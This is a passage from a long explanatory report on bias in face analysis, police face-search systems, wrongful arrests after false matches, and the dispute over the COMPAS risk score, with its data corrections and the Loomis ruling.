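Wood also wrote that the researchers had tested an outdated version. Amazon had updated the product in November 2018. It tested the new version on more than 12,000 pictures, with equal numbers of men and women from six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using old versions, and that Amazon had disclosed too little about its pictures for anyone to assess the result. The mugshot figures from 2021 also give reason to doubt that the update closed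 the gap.

At least 25 AI researchers signed the open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, as Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

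### Skin tone or something that goes with it

The parliament portraits show whom the errors affect but not what causes them, because the people with darker skin also differed from the others in hair, face shape and much else. Two teams tried to separate the effects of these features. Both teams had ties to companies in the dispute, but their methods are open to inspection.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM lightened or darkened only the skin in a close copy of the portrait set. IBM's service mostly classified the faces as it had before. Lightening corrected the results for only five or nine of 212 darker-skinned women, depending on the method. The team concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is a little too strong. The service had originally misclassified only about 35 of these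 women, so lightening corrected roughly a seventh to a quarter of the errors, though most had another cause.

Hair did not fully explain the racial gap. The service correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, but the gap remained when the team cropped the hair out of the pictures and used other classifiers. The team also looked for the parts of a face that were enough to produce the answer "female" and found lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup. Many training pictures show celebrities, so a model may learn to associate makeup with women.

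Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, some of them at Amazon's cloud division, used artificial faces instead in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They used an image generator to make grids of faces that varied in chosen features, such as skin tone and hair length, and asked people to judge the results. They then tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. On a copy of the parliament portraits, the classifiers had the familiar higher error rate for darker-skinned women. On the artificial faces, errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, and skin colour had no clear effect.

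The two teams therefore agree about skin but disagree about hair, including which women had short hair. Muthukumar's team classified 46% of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired, while Balakrishnan and colleagues saw almost none in nearly the same portraits. The generator that produced the artificial faces had learned mostly from white faces, so its darker faces may lack some of the features that cause errors in real photographs.

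The errors are just as frequent for the women concerned, but these findings change how to fix them. Adding dark-skinned celebrities to a training set would do little to reduce errors for a woman with short hair and no makeup. Muthukumar and colleagues recommended collecting faces that also vary by profession, cultural norms and economic status.

### Newer scales and benchmarks

Some researchers now replace the Fitzpatrick scale with the Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google has adopted for research on skin-tone bias. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses software to measure skin tone in each picture, so nobody has to label thousands of images by eye. It found that one of the image generators it tested produced darker and more varied skin tones than the others. Measuring skin tone separately from race can reveal, for instance, that a generator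 draws Black people only with light skin.

Building better test sets raises a problem of consent. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that audits of face systems can harm the people they are meant to protect. IBM, for example, responded to the 2018 findings by assembling a more varied set of photographs from Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to have their pictures used for face recognition.

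Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025 alongside a paper in Nature, is an attempt to avoid this. It contains over 10,000 images (AIhub, *Interview with Alice Xiang*, 2025) of nearly 2,000 paid participants from more than 80 countries (Engadget, *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*). Participants described themselves, whereas the 2018 study relied on other people's judgements of gender and skin. The benchmark also covers differences in cameras, lighting and distance (Hutiri and Hoag, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, 2025), which should help researchers distinguish errors related to skin from those caused by how the photograph was taken.

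However, the creators acknowledged that obtaining consent is costly and difficult, according to Nature Asia. It also keeps the collection small. Two thousand people from 80 countries is an average of 25 per country, so a comparison by country, gender and skin tone has few faces in each group.

Tests of current models have moved on from gender guessing, because users may also ask a general model that can discuss a picture to make a decision about the person in it. *FairLens* (2026) examines such models in high-stakes decisions. It checks whether outcomes differ between groups and whether a model declines to answer when the picture contains too little evidence. *Melange* (2026) uses 126,400 artificial images of 12,640 scenarios, covering seven demographic categories. The 2018 test counted errors on a question that had a correct answer, whereas models should decline to answer many of the newer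 questions, such as whether a stranger in a photograph looks trustworthy.

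## Police face searches and arrests of the wrong person

The services tested in Gender Shades labelled a single face. Police mostly want software that compares faces, because they have a picture of an unknown suspect and a database of people whose names they know. Engineers call this a one-to-many search, unlike the one-to-one comparison that unlocks a phone or checks a traveller against a passport.

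### How a face search works

The software converts each face into a template, a list of numbers designed so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It has already done this for every photo in the database. When an officer submits a picture, such as a still from a shop's security camera, the software compares its template with all the stored ones, gives each pair a similarity score, and returns the closest faces as a candidate list. The officer can limit the length of the list, set a minimum score, or do both. A person then looks through the candidates and decides whether any is the suspect.

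Without a threshold, every search returns somebody, even if the suspect is not in the database.

Even very rare errors add up in a large database. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million at the chosen threshold, a search that compares one face with ten million photos returns about ten innocent people, whether or not it also finds the culprit. At ten false matches per million, it returns about 100.

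False matches mostly occur between people of the same race, sex and age, so when one group has a higher false match rate, the extra people wrongly matched are mostly members of that group. Suppose the ten million photos are split evenly between people from groups A and B, strangers from different groups never match, and the false match rate is one per million within A and ten per million within B. A search for a suspect from A then returns about five innocent people, all from A, while a search for a suspect from B returns about 50, all from B.

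That gap can also widen without any change to the algorithm. If B accounts for eight million of the photos, a search for a suspect from B returns 80 innocent people, compared with two for a suspect from A. And if police search for suspects from B more often, more of their searches return the longer list.

### What NIST found

In December 2019 the US standards institute NIST published the largest test of these differences up to that time. NIST said the test covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million pictures of over 8 million people. NIST reported that rates of false positives, where the software matches pictures of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. Rates of false negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, differed much less.

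Most of this testing used one-to-one comparisons. For one-to-many searches, NIST used 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database and found more false positives for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). Some algorithms did not show this disparity, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. Inferring the racial gap in a particular police search from the 2019 headline figures therefore requires knowing which algorithm the police use.

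The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) argues that a rate can be 100 times higher for one group and still be tiny. On the US mugshots, the trade group reports, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. This is a fair point about passport gates, where the software makes one comparison per traveller, but a poor defence of police searches, because a false match rate of 1% would produce 100,000 innocent candidates in a database of ten million.

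NIST still tests new algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table is dated March 2025, compares each algorithm's false match rates for the worst-affected and least-affected groups. It also gives separate ratios for people born in East Africa and Eastern Europe. The comparisons pair good portraits of two strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to allow three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. At that rate, a search of a database of ten million would return about 300 innocent candidates, so a police search would need a stricter threshold. These one-to-one results also apply to searches that simply make many such comparisons and sort the scores, but some search algorithms work differently and need their own tests.

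The two kinds of error also have different causes, according to NIST. Bad photographs cause many of the missed matches, for example when a camera underexposes a dark-skinned face. False matches happen even with perfect photographs, mainly because the two faces are alike. An algorithm trained on few people from a group may also give pairs of strangers from that group similarity scores that are too high. Better cameras would therefore do little to prevent false matches, which put innocent people on candidate lists.

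### The test of the British police database

In December 2025, the British government published a test of its police face-search software, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. All UK police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs, and together they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office hired the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software, and the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

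The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It mixed them with about 180,000 real custody photos, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches the database contained a photo of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in 3,510. In another 3,914 searches the database had no photo of the volunteer, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the percentage of these searches that returned at least one false positive. The last row gives the percentage of the first set of searches that found the right person.

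| Person searched for | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 26.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 38.6 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Right person found, all groups | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.8 |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people returned a false candidate 5.5% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Nearly all the false positives for Black people came from searches for women. The figure for Black women is based on only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, still far above the rate for white women. At 0.70, the gap between the rates for Black and white women is much larger in percentage points, but the ratio falls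 from about 100 to about 5, so a ratio is of little use unless its threshold is also given.

These rates refer to the person in the submitted picture. A false match harms someone else, whose photo is in the database and who usually belongs to the same group.

The real system probably returns more false candidates than this at any threshold, because its database is about a hundred times larger and the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much security footage.

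The Home Office said the bias occurs in "a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software exceeds 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, and the racial gap appears at those thresholds.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold, but reversed the change the next month after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use when they asked. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear about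 the bias until the week before it commented. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested the new algorithm on the same pictures in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group.

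That is a big improvement, but a larger database would contain closer lookalikes, and worse pictures would lower the scores of correct matches. Both would narrow the gap between the scores of correct matches and lookalikes. When the laboratory deliberately set the threshold too low, Black women again had the highest false positive rate, 9.1%, compared with 3.2% for white women. There were so few volunteers that this difference could be due to chance.

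### Williams, Woodruff and Osorio

A face search returns a list of candidates, and police decide whether to arrest any of them. In the best-known American case, Detroit police handcuffed Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. A thief had stolen watches from a shop, and a search using a still from the security video had returned Williams's driver's licence photo. Police put the photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself picked Williams.

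Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Under the settlement, officers may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The department also had to train its officers in the technology's risks and review its cases since 2017 in which it used a match to get an arrest warrant.

The rule about line-ups matters because a line-up is often not independent confirmation of the software's match. The software has already searched a huge collection for the face most like the culprit's, so a witness who picks that face may only be noticing the same resemblance.

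Another Detroit case shows how much a line-up can matter in court. After a carjacking, police ran gas station video through face recognition and put a file photo of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked it. A judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025, finding that the officer did not immediately know of any evidence that ruled her out, Insurance Journal reported. Woodruff's lawyer, who planned to appeal, said investigators should have looked further.

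Published accounts mention no such line-up in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence and left when the teller refused. The newsletter Uniting Now (2026) reports in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition. The software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, and Kilmer settled on Osorio. According to the newsletter, the lawsuit claims that Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

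Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Meredith also refused to grant Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

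Meredith saw "good reason" to think the court would have refused the warrant if Detective Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling does not settle what happened, because judges generally assume that a plaintiff's account is true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Other federal courts do not have to follow the ruling.

Ohio judge Richard McMonagle had reached a similar view in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he threw out evidence in a Cleveland murder case because police had used a face match to get their search warrant, and that he compared the match to an anonymous tip. The comparison is a good one because police may follow up an anonymous tip, but they need something else before they can search a home or arrest anyone.

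### The known cases and their victims

By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The true number is probably higher, since a case becomes known only if the person learns about the search and talks to a lawyer or a reporter. Biometric Update reported that the ACLU's Nate Freed-Wessler considers such arrests more common than people think, especially among Black people. Even a full racial breakdown of the 15 cases would not show how much more often the technology fails for Black suspects, because that calculation also requires the number of searches for each group.

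Some victims are white, including Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Software flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, a city he had never visited, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Dillon's lawyers say police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime.

The Jacksonville sheriff, a defendant in Dillon's lawsuit, also runs the force that handled another Florida case. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the article, who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter for a time by a court order. Payne attributes several such arrests to faulty use of face recognition and insufficiently rigorous investigations.

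Dillon's case is consistent with the racial gaps that NIST and the British laboratory measured, because even a lower error rate produces false matches in a database of millions. The case also suggests that an algorithm with equal error rates for every race would not end these arrests.

### Errors, databases and officers

Three causes can combine to get an innocent Black person jailed. The algorithm may produce more false matches for Black faces, police may keep more photos of Black people and run more searches for them, and an officer may skip the checks that would have exposed the mistake.

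There is strong evidence that the false positive rates of face recognition algorithms differ by race, but the size of the gap varies between algorithms and can vary by sex within a race. Cognitec's algorithm had a false positive rate of only 0.4% for Black men at the 0.80 threshold, so a large gap for Black women cannot explain the arrest of a Black man. The algorithms that Detroit and Florence used may have had quite different gaps.

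Databases of booking photos contain only people whom police have arrested, and arrest records reflect policing as well as crime. In the figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, Black people made up about 10% of the white, Asian and Black people arrested in England and Wales, but 4% of the population. A larger share of innocent Black people is therefore exposed to a false match. American figures will differ. Some searches also use other photos, and the one that led to Williams found a driver's licence.

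The laboratory also concluded that the mix of people police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. It recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, first as if the people searched for had the same demographic makeup as the census population, and then as if they had the same makeup as people arrested. Black men rose from 5% to 16% of the innocent people at the top of the candidate lists, with the same algorithm and database. The test database was one-third Black, so neither percentage is a forecast for the real system.

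The arrests provide more direct evidence for the third cause than for the others. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's own policy treated a match as a lead that could not establish identity. In Reno, Nevada, an officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest of a man named Killinger "never should have happened" because a face match needed corroboration and there was none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Police might have cleared Osorio or Dillon before the arrest by checking where each had been on the day of the crime.

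Skipped checks explain why a false match led to an innocent person's arrest, but not why the software picked that particular person. If officers were equally careless with everyone, a racial gap in false matches would produce a racial gap in wrongful arrests. Better checking would reduce wrongful arrests in all groups, and most of all in the group with the most false matches.

### The case for using it

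The Home Office defends the technology as a fast way to identify suspects, as well as missing or dead people when other methods would not work. No officer could compare a security-camera image with 19 million photographs by eye. The Home Office also stresses that people make the decisions, because a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the result, and both must look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey. Nobody knows, however, how many people police questioned because of a false match.

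The laboratory tested only the algorithm and did not measure how many false candidates the human reviewers catch. The reviewers' task is difficult because everyone on the candidate list resembles the suspect.

Software makers argue that the worst results come from old products. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Version 5.9 was on sale by then. The Idemia results support the claim that newer algorithms can be much better, but they also make it harder to excuse a police force that keeps an old one after learning about its gap.

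It is less clear how much the searches help police. Scottish police ran 4,006 searches of the national database and a second image database, and 81 of them, about 2%, led to a positive match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. The review called the technology's overall effectiveness limited. The 56% figure that British police chiefs wanted to restore is the share of searches that returned a potential match, even if every candidate was innocent.

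## COMPAS and the dispute over ProPublica's findings

Many American courts consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and what sentence to impose after a conviction. The most disputed of these scores is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker was called Northpointe in 2016 and now trades as equivant.

### What goes into a COMPAS score

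COMPAS dates from the 1990s and was developed from an older risk questionnaire, the LSI-R, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. It uses information from a defendant's criminal file and from an interview, with questions such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

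COMPAS calculates a raw score and ranks it against a comparison population to produce a score from 1 to 10. A 10 places someone in the riskiest tenth of that population but does not correspond to a fixed chance of rearrest.

Northpointe has published the general form of the COMPAS calculation. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reproduces the formula for the violent-crime score, which adds three subscales (history of violence, history of noncompliance, and work and education) and subtracts amounts for the person's current age and age at first arrest. The company keeps secret how much weight each item gets and how the answers combine into a subscale.

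The number of inputs COMPAS uses is disputed. Critics usually say 137, the number of questions on the questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the risk assessment uses only six, and that most of the questions concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment. The two counts may measure different things. In the documentation that Rudin and colleagues used, each score combines two ages with three subscales, which draw on 26 questions.

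### ProPublica's test

ProPublica's article opened with two arrests in Broward County. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Such pairs are easy to find in hindsight, so ProPublica's argument depends on the county's full data.

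ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. The reporters matched names and birth dates to court and jail records up to April 2016. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

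ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
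| Not flagged, later rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were more likely than their white counterparts to be flagged, while white defendants who were rearrested were more likely than their Black counterparts to have a low score. The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It was also a poor predictor, since only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

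To test whether longer criminal records among Black defendants explained the gap, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a medium or high score from several characteristics at once: race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general reoffending and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime.

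The 77% figure matches the model's result for one type of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and is not later rearrested for violence. The model gives him a 9.6% chance of a medium or high violence score if he is white and a 17.0% chance if he is Black. For a man with a long record, the chance is higher to begin with, so the relative difference is smaller.

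### The replies

In its July 2016 reply, Northpointe did not dispute that the false positive rates differed, but argued that they were the wrong measure because they do not account for the difference in base rates. As Barenstein (2019) recounts in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the company instead measured how often each label turned out to be wrong. In ProPublica's own table, 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants were not rearrested. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

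Both sides were therefore reading the same table correctly. Northpointe's measure suits a judge, who knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway. A score can rarely satisfy both measures, as the next section explains.

An independent critique followed in September 2016. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, wrote that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for testing whether an assessment is biased. Under those standards, a test can be fair even if one group scores higher on average, as long as it is calibrated. They reanalysed the data for 5,278 Black and white defendants and found these rearrest rates:

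| COMPAS category | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve predictions of rearrest. The score also ranked people about equally well within each race. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. This is good evidence against the idea that a score of 7 implies a very different risk of rearrest for a Black defendant than for a white one. The small differences that remain suggest that COMPAS slightly understated the rearrest risk of Black defendants.

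Flores and colleagues also objected, rightly, that ProPublica had made too much of one result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance even with a sample of over 10,000 people. Their objection that ProPublica tested the scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had built them for people on probation or parole, is weaker. Broward County was using the scales on people awaiting trial, so that was the right group for judging the county's practice.

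Flores and colleagues also objected that COMPAS gives probabilities in three bands, which ProPublica had converted into a yes-or-no prediction. This is true of the score, but a judge who has to release or detain someone makes a yes-or-no decision. When Flores and colleagues recalculated the error rates, counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, close to the threefold gap ProPublica had found at that cut-off.

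Neither side's figures can show whether the arrest data were biased. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that rearrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but wrote that the gap in average scores pointed to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". Arrest data cannot support that conclusion, because if police arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders, a score can predict arrest equally well for both races and still overstate how much crime Black defendants will commit.

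### The error in ProPublica's data

ProPublica published its data, which soon became a standard test set for research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, noticed that the data contained too many reoffenders.

ProPublica's mistake concerned people scored after April 1, 2014, whom it could not follow for a full two years. Someone scored in November 2014, for example, had only 17 months before the records ended. ProPublica rightly dropped such people if they had not been rearrested, but kept them if they had. This added 998 reoffenders and inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

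Barenstein removed the 998 people and recalculated the results by race:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested, and the mistake had not affected them. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held. The correction slightly weakened Northpointe's defence, because the difference in predictive value grew from four percentage points to six, though flagged Black defendants were still more likely to be rearrested than flagged white defendants. It also makes COMPAS look less useful overall, since 48% of the people it flagged were not rearrested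 within two years, compared with 39% in the original data.

Northpointe had reanalysed ProPublica's data, as had Flores and colleagues, and neither spotted the problem. Anyone could have found it because ProPublica had released its files, but people outside the company that makes COMPAS cannot check the tool in the same way.

### Age, race and the hidden formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the formula from the Broward data. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score falls in a straight line with age. To test this, they looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. Those scores formed a curve, with the general score falling by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

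This undermines ProPublica's regression, which sorted everyone into three age bands and so treated a 19-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. Because race and age are correlated in the Broward data, a model that handles age too crudely can attribute to race a difference that comes from age. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that adding race barely helped to predict the rest of the score. In their most accurate model of the general score, it reduced the typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506.

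They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. That is plausible, but the test was limited. Their models explained the rest of the score poorly, and the data lacked the answers about work, education and drug use. COMPAS might rely heavily on those answers, which could be correlated with race. The researchers raised this possibility and acknowledged that only the company could confirm their reconstruction.

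Their criticism applies to the 45% and 77% figures but not to the error table. They found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, so a model can produce a large gap in error rates without using questions about poverty or family.

The researchers also found people with long records and very low scores. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk may have entered something incorrectly, or the formula may give little weight to such a history. With a published formula, a defence lawyer or prosecutor could find out which. Rudin and colleagues argue that courts should use simple public models instead.

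### Untrained people against the software

Courts might have a reason to accept the secrecy of COMPAS if it predicted reoffending much better than people do. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and past offences, and guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The researchers also built a simple formula that used only age and number of prior convictions, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

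The company replied that the researchers had probably developed and tested their two-item formula on the same data, which tends to exaggerate accuracy. It also argued that matching the combined judgement of a crowd showed that COMPAS worked.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the experiment made the task too easy. The descriptions contained almost only good predictors of reoffending, whereas a real case file is full of irrelevant and misleading details. Participants also learned after every guess whether they were right, while judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released.

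*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested these objections with 645 participants. Repeating the original set-up gave nearly the original result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. The gap was wider for violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right in 89% of cases, while participants were right in 83% with feedback and 60% without it. Participants kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

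A person who predicted that nobody would be rearrested would have matched the 89%, so a better comparison is how well people and software rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues compared participants' rankings with those of the LSI-R for a group in which 9% returned to prison. The half that the LSI-R rated riskiest included 74% of the people who went back, compared with 58% for the half that the participants rated riskiest and 50% for a half picked at random.

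Risk scores do seem to beat unaided human judgement under realistic conditions. That supports using some score, but not necessarily COMPAS, because a two-item formula that anyone can read did about as well as COMPAS's secret one in Broward County.

### The Loomis case

Seven weeks after ProPublica's report, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on whether a judge may use a secret score in sentencing. Prosecutors said the defendant, Eric Loomis, had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

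The report that accompanied the scores warned that they were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to consider them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The sentence included six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

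Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check its accuracy because the method was secret, that it assessed him by the behaviour of a group, and that it took his sex into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

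All seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it does not determine the sentence. Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the score. The court also reasoned that, although the formula was secret, Loomis could check whether his answers and criminal record were correct. He could find a typing error this way but could not tell whether the formula gave his record too much weight.

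The argument about sex was weaker. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate test for women. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Ignoring sex would have overstated the risk for women.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Officials must now tell judges that the method is secret and that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. The ruling cited ProPublica's analysis among those that "raise concerns" about how the risk factors correlate with race, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had told ProPublica he did not design COMPAS for sentencing.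 The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

A judge who reads a warning of this kind knows to be careful with the score but cannot tell from it whether the score is too high or too low for a particular defendant.

### What judges do with the scores

The error rates in Broward County describe the score, but a flag harms a defendant only if it changes a judge's decision. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Kentucky, which has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. Kentucky used its own scoring system, so the results may not apply to COMPAS.

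Until June 2011, Kentucky judges could see a defendant's risk level but got no advice on how to use it. A new policy then recommended that they not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk, but it did not change how risk was calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the advice had not changed, and found that decisions not to set money bail rose by 50%.

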